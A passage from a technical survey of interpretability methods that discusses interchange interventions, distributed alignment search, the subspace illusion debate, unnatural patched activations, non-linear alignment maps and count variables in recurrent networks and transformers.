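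The objection about different information applies to MAS almost unchanged. Suppose a colour network and a digit network each represent their ten classes as equally spaced clusters centred on the origin. An orthogonal matrix and a scaling factor can map any class in one network to any class in the other, so swapping the class could succeed in all four directions. Limiting the aligned subspace to a few dimensions would not prevent this, because ten equally spaced clusters span only nine.

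Whether this is a fault depends on the claim being tested. An interchange intervention tests what the receiving network does with a value after the swap, not how the source network arrived at it, so a high score would be poor evidence that the colour and digit networks recognise the same features. But when Grant copies the number of remaining operations from an arithmetic network into a counting network, the two are supposed to obtain the number in different ways, and the experiment tests only whether both can use it.

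## When a patched activation is one the network would never produce

An interchange intervention combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination without the intervention. IIA depends only on the output, so it doesn't measure whether this happens. In the AND network, swapping the first neuron's value creates such a combination in all twelve cases where the base and source differ, yet the output is correct in eleven of them.

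With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source input, for example, the patched activation is (0.94, 0.94), while the network's own activation for (1, 1) is (0.60, 1.28). Both sum to 1.88, so the network outputs True either way. A swap is more worrying if it succeeds only because an unnatural activation triggers a computation that plays no part in ordinary runs. Stitches trained on labels also drifted towards unnatural activations in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments.

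Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Exchanging coordinates is guaranteed to give a natural activation only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The AND network's four activations are the corners of a square tilted by 20 degrees, so exchanging the values of individual neurons gives activations outside the set. DAS can rotate the square to line up with the axes, so that every swap gives one of the four corners. No rotation can keep every swap within the natural set if some combinations of the variables' values never occur.

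### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can succeed without changing the part of the network that normally carries the variable. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output, because h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0.

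Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful swap should make the network output 5.

| Direction exchanged | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixture is the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's value along v is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The two activations differ along v only because of h₁, but the swap spreads this difference over h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect, but the change in h₂ gives h₂ a value that no input produces and adds 4 to the output. h₃ still has the base's value, 1.

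Testing all four directions of exchange, as MAS does, would not expose this. Suppose we align h₃ in one copy of the toy network with the mixture in another copy, scaling by √2 to match their sizes. By hand calculation, every swap within and between the two networks succeeds.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to copy the other name. They trained DAS to find a single direction for this position in layer 8's residual stream, which carries the signal to the later heads, and another in the layer's MLP, a small two-stage network that seemed to contribute little to the task. A matrix reduces the MLP's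 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation.

They then removed the part of each learned direction that lay in the null space and repeated the swaps with the remainder. For the residual stream, they instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read, because the later layers as a whole read every direction. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. Above 100%, the model prefers the repeated name on average, which is the intended effect.

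| Part exchanged | MLP, log odds | MLP, IIA | Residual stream, log odds | Residual stream, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Null-space part only | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The direction in the residual stream has nearly the same effect without its null-space part, while the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect. Exchanging the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original answer. When the experimenters replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The success of a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that training put the variable in that layer.

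### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such cases occur but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that if directions are judged by removing their null-space part, some that everyone considers faithful also fail. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the second part raises the output from 1 only to 1.8 instead of to 5.

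This figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to unit length to strengthen their case, but by hand calculation the rescaled swap gives exactly 5, so the drop disappears. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ gives 2.6 without rescaling and also 5 with it, so neither form of the test singles out the mixture. The toy network has only one output number, so every direction that affects that number has the same remainder, up to length. In GPT-2's MLP, the remainder can point anywhere in a space of up to 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative.

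The reply also questions the evidence from real language models. An IIA of 4.2% is tiny for a model that solves 91.6% of the prompts, and Wu and colleagues read it as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that log odds can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2, however, typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% would lower this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because three such components together would change the answer. Still, an experimenter who relied on IIA would not have accepted the direction in the MLP.

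Swaps succeeded far more often in a second experiment, which tested factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model. Patching along a single direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished without the direction's null-space part. But the experimenters trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably overfits, and that it aligns the network only with a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. The first experiment did use held-out prompts, but its IIA was very low, so neither experiment shows a direction that has high IIA on new pairs and depends on its null-space part.

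Both sides agree that, in rotated coordinates, the toy network computes x − x + x. The mixture holds one copy of x, a perpendicular direction holds another whose effect cancels it, and h₃ holds a third. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, it is artificial to call one of these copies the real one. But they doubt that this description fits language models, because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair. Wu and colleagues see the pairs as facts about distributed representations that a method should be able to discover.

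Researchers still disagree about whether two directions that normally cancel each other should count as part of the network's mechanism. If the claim is about how GPT-2 ordinarily passes on the position of a name, the result for the whole MLP activation seems more relevant than the result for the learned direction. If exchanging the layer's whole activation does not transfer the position, the layer is unlikely to be important to how the network normally passes it on.

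### Measuring the divergence

Experimenters can partly judge whether patched activations are natural by measuring their distance from natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which treats the natural and patched activations as two clouds of points and finds the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they compute the same distance between two sets of natural activations.

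Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention moved activations from natural ones: Boundless DAS on the price task from the Alpaca study; mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions; and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. All three moved activations further from the natural activations than the baseline. They stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because one cannot tell from distance alone whether the divergence affects a conclusion.

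The earth mover's distance can also miss errors, since it ignores which patched activation belongs to which swap. If every swap in a counting network produced a natural activation for the wrong count, the patched and natural activations could still have the same distribution. Other measures in the same study apply to individual activations, such as the distance from each one to the nearest natural activation or to a flat surface fitted to its neighbours. These would not detect a wrong count either, so they complement IIA but can't replace it.

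### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null space. For a function ψ that stands for the rest of the network and a set X of activations, they define this space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X}

The difference between (0.94, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28) in the AND network is of this kind. A swap is also harmless if it changes a variable's size but later layers depend only on its sign. It might combine a small positive value with features that normally accompany a large one, but the output stays the same because the value is still positive.

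Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim being tested. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the natural activation for an output of 5 is (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and swapping the mixture gives (3, 2, 1). Both are unnatural, but they differ from (5, 0, 5) only in ways that do not change the output, so neither difference matters to a claim about the output alone. But a claim that the mixture normally carries x would be wrong, because the swap works by giving h₂ a value that it never naturally has.

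Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after an intervention. Their worked example has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds their outputs and chooses class A if the total is positive and class B if it is zero. The third unit outputs zero for every natural activation. Mean-difference patching changes the network's choice from B to A for both natural class B activations, so a score based on outputs counts both as successes. In one case, the total of 0.25 comes from the first unit, which is also active for some natural class A activations. In the other, the total of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit.

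As a check, they move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The third unit becomes inactive and the network returns to class B, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the success. This check is too strict. A hand calculation shows that it also reverses the result in the other case, which did not involve the third unit. Both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural class A activations. The network assigns this midpoint to class B, so a point between natural activations need not behave like either of them.

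A divergence that is harmless in every tested context can also change the network's output in others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the patch that activates the third unit, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the patch, by hand calculation, the value would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this difference. Testing every context is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and checking the intervention in varied contexts.

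### The counterfactual latent loss

An experimenter can penalise divergence while training the alignment map, as well as measure it afterwards. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced with MAS, does this using recordings of the network's ordinary activity. The causal model specifies the value each variable should have after a swap, and the experimenter searches the recordings for an activation in which the variables already have those values. For example, if a swap should leave a counting network in its response phase with five responses left, a suitable recording comes from an ordinary run at that stage.

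If h′ is the patched activation and h_CL is the recorded one, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

The first term penalises the distance between the two vectors, and the second rewards a small angle between them. In the toy network, the recorded activation for the value 5 is (5, 0, 5). By hand calculation, the loss is 11.6 for the swap of the mixture and 7.6 for the swap of h₃. It reaches its minimum of −0.5 for a swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2, which produces (5, 0, 5) exactly. All three swaps make the network output 5, so training on outputs alone would not favour any of them. The loss favours the direction in which activations naturally vary, which makes swaps more natural, but it doesn't isolate what the network uses because this direction includes h₁, which has no effect.

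Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on the price task. With a small weight, the loss reduced the earth mover's distance while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. Because the prices varied almost continuously, the dataset contained few activations with exactly the right values, so the experimenters generated a suitable prompt for each swap.

They tested a modified version of the loss on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and sixteen of noise, which a small classifier sorted into ten classes. This version compares only the parts of the vectors in the aligned subspaces, and in this test it fully replaced the usual training on outputs. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions fell by about 78%, from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.7% with ordinary training and 99.9% with the new loss, so the difference in divergence was almost undetectable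 from IIA.

The difference appeared when the experimenters tested maps on classes that were spaced differently from the training classes. Maps trained with the new loss then had higher IIA. Across thirty trained maps, those with greater divergence during training tended to have lower IIA on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in that IIA. But the maps came from three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of this relationship.

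The remedy also reduces harmless divergence along the dimensions it compares, and a hidden pathway can still be active when the distance is smaller. Grant and colleagues also describe obtaining h_CL by averaging several recordings with the same variable values. As in the example with classes A and B, the network may treat such an average differently from each recording.

### A network that can only be recorded

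Grant originally designed the loss for comparisons in which experimenters can record one network but not intervene on it. Neuroscientists are often in this position with a brain. They can swap recorded activations into an artificial network and observe the result, but they cannot write an activation back into the brain. MAS must then be trained without two of its four swap directions, those into the recorded network from the other network and from itself. Maps trained this way fail when an experimenter does try to write into that network, as an earlier section described.

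The counterfactual latent loss supplies a substitute. The swap formula needs only a base activation from the recorded network, a source activation and the two maps, so the experimenter can calculate the patched activation without inserting it anywhere. The loss compares this vector with a recording that already has the intended values. The total loss is then

L = ε · L_CL + (1 − ε) · L_accessible

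where L_accessible is the usual error in outputs for swaps into the accessible network, and ε sets the balance between the two.

Grant tested this on two counting GRUs, treating one as if it could only be recorded but still intervening on it to evaluate the maps. One baseline, behavioural stitching, trained a map from the recorded network into the accessible one, using the accessible network's outputs. The other, activation-matching stitching, trained a map in the opposite direction, using only the distance to suitable recordings. For swaps into the recorded network, MAS with the new loss achieved the highest IIA, ahead of activation matching, the best existing method. For swaps into the accessible network, it did as well as MAS with full access to both networks.

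A swap plausibly has an advantage over activation matching because, unlike a stitch, it does not have to reproduce the activity in the recorded network's null space. Grant therefore expects the advantage to grow with the amount of such activity. But this version of the loss compares whole vectors, so it still penalises harmless differences between the base and the recording.

The test also used information that would be unavailable in a real application. Grant reported scores from the training step with the highest IIA for swaps into the network treated as inaccessible, and chose the best of three values of ε and three subspace sizes. An experimenter with only recordings from that network could not measure this IIA and would have to make these choices another way. The published scores may therefore be higher than the method would achieve in practice.

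The experimenter could not verify the final map either, because a small counterfactual latent loss shows only that the calculated activations resemble recorded ones, not that inserting them would produce the intended behaviour. Grant accepts that verification requires some way of stimulating the brain, such as optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. Grant proposes recording first, training the maps on the recordings, and stimulating only to evaluate them. This would reduce the amount of stimulation, but selecting the training step as in the GRU test would require more stimulation before the final evaluation.

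## How flexible the learned map may be

Almost every alignment map so far has been a rotation, sometimes with a scaling factor, but the swap formula works with any invertible map. A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation misses. It can also give a high IIA for a variable the network does not use, because the map can do some of the computation itself.

### A map that fits any causal model

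The AND network shows how far this can go. Take an odd causal model with one variable, V, for whether the two inputs differ. The model answers True if the first input is 1 and the inputs do not differ, which is correct for all four inputs. When we exchange V, the first input comes from the base and V from the source, which gives these counterfactual labels:

| Base input | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
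|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | False | False | False | False |
| (1, 0) | True | False | False | True |
| (0, 1) | False | False | False | False |
| (1, 1) | True | False | False | True |

No linear map can produce these labels, whether or not it is a rotation. After a linear swap, the sum that decides the network's answer is a number that depends on the base plus a linear function of the source's two inputs. For any base, the sums for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore have the same total as the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the base (1, 0), the labels require the first two sums to each exceed 1.8 and the other two to each be at most 1.8, so the totals could not be equal.

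An arbitrary invertible map avoids this constraint. We give the four ordinary activations the codes (5, 5), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (8, 8), in the order of the table, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate is the aligned subspace. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the swap gives (5, 6). No ordinary input has this code, so we can choose which activation the inverse map sends it to. We choose one very close to (0.60, 1.28), the activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs True, as required. Of the twelve such mixed codes that swaps produce, we send three to activations near (0.60, 1.28) and the other nine to activations near those for which the network outputs False. All sixteen swaps then succeed, although the network never computes whether its inputs differ.

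Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a construction of this kind works in general. Their theorem applies to any network and causal model that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
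3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for each variable in the causal model to have its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Under these conditions, there are invertible maps, one for each layer, that make every interchange intervention succeed.

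The proof builds the maps layer by layer. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, while each coordinate can take uncountably many values. A map can therefore give every activation a code that can be identified from any one of its coordinates. A swap mixes coordinates from different codes, but the mixed code still contains enough information to determine the counterfactual label. The map must then turn the mixed code back into an activation that produces that label. Because a network's output varies continuously with its activation, uncountably many activations produce each label, so an unused one is always available.

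The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding, and found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network. The fifth condition is necessary because a swap that replaces no values gives the network's ordinary answer, whatever map is used. Swaps from a different input don't have this limit, so even a network that can't do the task may reach a high IIA.

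The measures of divergence in the previous section might not detect such a map because, as in the example, it can place each patched activation as close as we like to an ordinary one with the right output. The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that training can find them from limited data or that they work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

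### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three families of maps to see what training finds in practice. The first leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to exchange. The second is the orthogonal maps that DAS uses. The third is reversible residual networks (RevNets), which split a vector into two halves and alternately add a non-linear function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order recovers the original vector, however complicated the functions are.

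On the equality task, orthogonal maps reproduced the earlier pattern, with IIA for the two-equalities model falling substantially by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA no longer fell and was nearly perfect at all three layers. The same happened for the model whose only variable is left equality.

These results need not conflict. If the third layer still has faint traces of the two equalities, a RevNet can amplify them, whereas an orthogonal map finds only what is linearly available. But when an experimenter uses IIA to locate a variable, the answer depends on the family of maps.

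The causal model whose only variable is the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with all three families of maps, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limited capacity of their RevNet, which exceeded 0.99 IIA on its training data with 1,000 examples but did not exceed 0.55 with 1,280,000. Exchanging the first object is difficult because the map has to separate inputs that have the same two equality values, and the network gives these inputs very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest such activations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for activations whose equality values differed.

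Sutter and colleagues also applied the maps to the same kind of network before training, when its accuracy was at chance. The most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% at the first layer in the best of five runs. Simpler maps scored lower on the untrained network, and their scores rose gradually as the network learned the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. These experiments used Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The causal model has one variable, which is whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet with a RevNet at the middle layer, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. After training, it was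 lower for the two small models, perhaps because their activations had become less varied in direction.

The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy began to rise only around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every step, including step zero. With orthogonal maps, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

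An untrained transformer can produce these scores because its random layers still preserve which names the prompt contained and in what order. The RevNet can compute the pattern from this information and then select an activation that makes the transformer output the required name. In effect, the map has learned the task, and the transformer only supplies the inputs and converts the selected activation into an output.

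### Rotations on untrained networks

Restricting the map to rotations limits this problem but does not remove it. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. The inputs had 16 numbers, four for each object, and the hidden layer varied in size. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

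Geiger and colleagues had expected this, because a larger random layer gives DAS more random structure to search. They regard the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from such structure. The result for small networks supports this claim, but the result for large ones suggests that it needs qualifying, because a wide random layer computes many non-linear functions of the input, and some combination of them may happen to behave like the variable.

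The search also has more free parameters in a wider layer. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer takes k(d − k) parameters, because the axes inside the subspace don't matter. That is 64 for an eight-dimensional subspace in a layer of 16 neurons, and about 12,700 in a layer of 1,600. A deep RevNet has far more freedom than this, but a linear map still does not rule out artificial success in a wide network. Sutter and colleagues found that orthogonal maps sometimes gave Pythia a higher IIA than its ordinary accuracy, so they suspect that even these maps may partly learn the task.

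### Several causal models for one network

A high IIA can be ambiguous even without a learned map. Méloux and colleagues found their two perfectly aligned algorithms for exclusive-or by searching subsets of neurons, so excessive freedom in a learned map cannot explain the result.

Two causal models can both fit a network without contradicting each other. For example, a network that follows the two-equalities model should also pass the swaps for the model with left equality alone, which is the same model with one step left out. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that do conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if both cover the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but use different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found both kinds of conflict among alignments with an IIA of 1.

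They also tried the opposite strategy of first finding a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then interpreting it. Many different parts reproduced exclusive-or perfectly, and a single part often allowed several interpretations, so the problem isn't specific to IIA.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or allow someone to control it, and several explanations can meet that standard. But showing that a network follows one algorithm rather than another requires evidence that rules out the alternative. The networks in their experiment were very small, with only four possible inputs, so the results do not show how often incompatible models would pass a larger and more varied set of swaps.

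### The case for linear maps and the case against

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between families of maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps keep IIA informative but can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. If the maps don't have to be linear, almost any causal model can score well, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

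One argument for linear maps is that they can do little of the task themselves. In the AND network, no linear map could create a variable for whether the inputs differ. A network's layers also begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, so the next layer can readily use a variable that a linear map can isolate. The Pythia results fit this argument, since IIA with orthogonal maps rose along with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this pattern favours linear encoding, but they say they cannot justify it formally.

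The case against linear maps starts from evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix.

Within a single network, a rotation can still work for curves. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so exchanging a single direction would not be enough, but DAS can exchange the whole plane as a block of two dimensions.

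A code that depends on context is harder. Suppose a network stores two variables a and b, each 1 or −1, as the activation (ab, b). The first neuron equals a when b is 1 and −a when b is −1. We want to exchange a and leave b unchanged.

| Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | Base activation | Source activation | Activation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
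| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

In the first row, the source minus the base is (0, 2), and in the second it is (0, −2). Both swaps must change the base activation by (−2, 0). A linear map turns opposite differences into opposite changes, so it cannot make both swaps. A non-linear map that multiplies the first neuron by the second can, because it turns (ab, b) into (a, b), and applying it again restores the original activation. In a network like this, a low IIA with linear maps would be misleading.

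In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) reports that an invertible non-linear map influenced one behaviour of two chat models far more effectively than a linear map trained with the same objective. Its effect was small in early layers and largest in middle ones. Kim takes this as evidence that the method is not powerful enough to find an effective feature at every layer. The difference between layers is evidence against the map having the extreme freedom described in the theorem. But Kim reports no comparison with an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the chat models and how much from the map.

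### What follows for two networks

MAS learns a map for each network, so the flexibility of either map can affect the result. The findings about DAS apply to the swaps within each network, and the score Grant reports for a pair cannot exceed the within-network score of either member. If rotations cannot align a variable in a small untrained network, any pair that includes this network will therefore score poorly. With non-linear maps or very wide layers, the within-network scores may be artificially high, so this limit gives less protection against an inflated score for the pair.

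Sutter and colleagues prove their theorem for one network at a time, so swaps between networks need a separate argument. Their construction seems to extend to two networks, though the argument here is a sketch rather than a published proof. Suppose networks A and B each meet the five conditions for their own tasks. We give every ordinary activation in either network its own code and never use the same number in two codes. A swap from A into B then combines part of a code from A with the rest of a code from B. No ordinary activation in B has this combined code, so B's map can turn it into any unused activation that produces the counterfactual label.

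The same reasoning applies from B into A. Unrestricted maps would therefore let any two such networks exchange any variable that appears in both causal models, with an IIA of 1 in all four directions. Neither requiring invertible maps nor reporting the lowest score would prevent this. Sutter and colleagues trained maps only for single networks, so their experiments did not test how easily gradient descent would find such a pair of maps.

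Grant's maps are far more restricted. For two networks with 128 numbers per activation and an aligned subspace of 16 dimensions, each network's subspace has 1,792 free parameters. Matching the axes of one subspace to those of the other adds 120, and the relative scale adds one, for a total of 3,705. Grant's method fits these parameters to 10,000 swaps. This makes memorising individual pairs less likely, but the map could still rely on accidental structure in both networks.

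Non-uniqueness probably also applies to comparisons between two networks. If several causal models fit each network, a successful exchange is evidence that the variable plays the role the experimenter tested, but it does not establish that both networks follow the same causal model in their remaining steps.

### Controls that keep the test informative

The most direct control is to fit the same family of maps to an untrained copy of the network, training the map on the same data for the same amount of time. If IIA is as high there, the result is no evidence that the network learned the variable. But the difference between the two scores doesn't reliably measure what the network learned, since the smallest Pythia models had lower IIA after training than before. Tracking IIA and ordinary accuracy throughout the network's training is more informative. For two networks, it would make sense to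 replace each in turn with an untrained copy, in case one map alone is producing the high IIA.

Swapping a random subspace of the same size measures how often a swap succeeds without any search, which depends partly on how the experimenter chose the pairs. It does not measure how much a search could gain from accidental structure. The subspace illusion shows that even a single learned direction can exploit such structure.

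In their study of real, imagined and believed facts, Steele and colleagues use several checks, partly in response to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. They keep the subspace small and linear, and count only how much better it does than a random subspace and a simple swap with no learned mechanism. They also test predictions that an accidental fit would be unlikely to satisfy, such as transfer between kinds of context. In another test, the model had to apply a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour, and separate subspaces controlled the conclusion it drew and the colour it reported. These further predictions matter more than the linear restriction, which would do little on its own to rule out an accidental fit because DAS can find a fit even in wide untrained networks.

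Researchers can test whether a map can fit almost any hypothesis by comparing rival causal models. The comparison is fair only if each rival gets the same family of maps, subspace size and amount of training. Even then, a large gap in accuracy can be misleading evidence for the higher-scoring model. In the equality experiments with a RevNet, the two-equalities model scored almost perfectly while the first-object model stayed at chance. But the same kind of map also brought the two-equalities model above 80% in an untrained network. The first-object model failed because its variable was harder for the RevNet to extract, so the comparison also needed a test on the untrained network.

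A flexible map can perform well on new pairs of inputs even if the network doesn't use the variable. The RevNets performed well on held-out prompts even when Pythia was untrained, because the same names appeared in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. A test set should therefore contain new names, objects or numbers, not just new combinations of familiar ones. A flexible map may also fail on new names when the network does use the variable, so it helps to include a case where the variable is known to exist.

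Experimenters can also vary the capacity of the map and report IIA at each size. Exchanging a variable through a small linear subspace is a stronger finding than exchanging one that requires an eight-layer RevNet. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and proposed remedies such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, or counting the information needed to describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the question. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code and explicitly trading off accuracy against complexity elsewhere.

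## Shared number variables in recurrent networks and transformers

Counting tasks are a good test of shared variables because the experimenter knows the correct count after every token. With twenty possible counts, a swap is also much less likely to succeed by chance than in a task with two answers.

### The tasks and the networks

In the basic version of the counting task described earlier, Grant draws the number of demonstration tokens uniformly from 1 to 20 and picks each token at random from three types. Three other versions change the network's input or required output.

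| Version | Required number of responses | After five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Same as the demonstrations | 5 |
| Shared token | Same, but demonstrations and responses use one token type | 5 |
| Remainder | Remainder after division by 4 | 1 |
| Rounding | Nearest multiple of 3 | 6 |

None of these tasks has a symbol for any number, so the network has to find its own way of representing the count.

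Grant's GRUs and LSTMs each have one recurrent layer, and the transformers have two layers with one attention head each. All of them exceed 99.99% accuracy. Grant trained two networks from different random starting points for each version of the task, and added two more for comparisons between networks of the same type. A comparison between two types therefore uses only four pairs of networks.

A transformer could solve the basic task from the trigger's position in the sequence. To prevent this, Grant trained the transformers on sequences in which each token before the trigger had a 20% chance of being a "void" token that doesn't count. The tests used ordinary sequences.

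### The count in recurrent networks

The DAS results for these architectures come mainly from *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Grant and colleagues trained five networks per condition to at least 99% accuracy. The accuracy test included the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, which they had left out of training, so the networks had not simply memorised each quantity.

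They compared two causal models that give the same answers. One has a single count, which goes up with each demonstration and down with each response. The other counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two numbers are equal. Suppose the base sequence has three demonstrations and one response so far, and the source sequence has two demonstrations. Replacing the base's single count with the source's leaves two responses to go, whereas replacing only its number of demonstrations leaves one.

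The table gives IIA in percent. The "linear" maps can stretch and shear the activations and also add a constant shift.

| Network and variable | Map | Basic task | Shared token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, single count | Orthogonal | 95 | 37 |
| GRU, number of demonstrations | Orthogonal | 48 | 25 |
| GRU, single count | Linear | 99 | 99 |
| GRU, number of demonstrations | Linear | 92 | 97 |
| LSTM, single count | Orthogonal | 99 | 96 |
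| LSTM, number of demonstrations | Orthogonal | 54 | 86 |

A swap succeeds only if the whole remaining sequence is correct. Even if swapping the single count had no effect, about 8% of swaps would still succeed because the base and source sometimes have the same count. This figure is a hand calculation from the published sampling procedure.

On the basic task, the single count fits both architectures much better than separate counts do. A plot of one GRU's hidden states along their two main directions of variation is consistent with this. The state moves in steps along a line during the demonstrations, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line during the responses.

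In the shared-token GRU, by contrast, the state jumps back to the start of a parallel line after the trigger and moves in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the quantity. A linear map can still recover the single count from this GRU almost perfectly, and the number of demonstrations nearly as well, probably because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts and a linear map can compute a difference. Grant and colleagues therefore do not conclude that this GRU has a distinct count variable. The LSTMs reached 96% on the same task with an orthogonal map, so two recurrent architectures that learn the same task can differ in how cleanly they separate the count.

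In an LSTM with 20 numbers in its activation, two neurons followed the count closely, but copying both gave an IIA of only 40%, with no consistent pattern in the errors. Grant and colleagues call the number variable "graded" because, in a GRU on the basic task, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or when the base and source counts were far apart. Small counts are more common in training, which may explain part of the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

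### Why the count does not carry forward in a transformer

DAS gave an IIA of 13% for the count in the first-layer output of the basic-task transformers, not far above the 8% that a swap with no effect would give. As described earlier, replacing the whole first-layer activation also had almost no effect, so the low IIA isn't due to the alignment map. In transformers trained with void tokens, this replacement left behaviour unchanged in 95% of runs.

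The transformer seems to recompute the count from the tokens at every step instead of storing it. In the causal model of this process, each demonstration is worth +1 and each response −1, and the network stops when the sum reaches zero. This model also predicts the results of swaps. After three demonstrations and two responses, the sum is 1, so one response remains. If the experimenter gives the last response the value of a demonstration, the sum becomes 3 and three responses remain.

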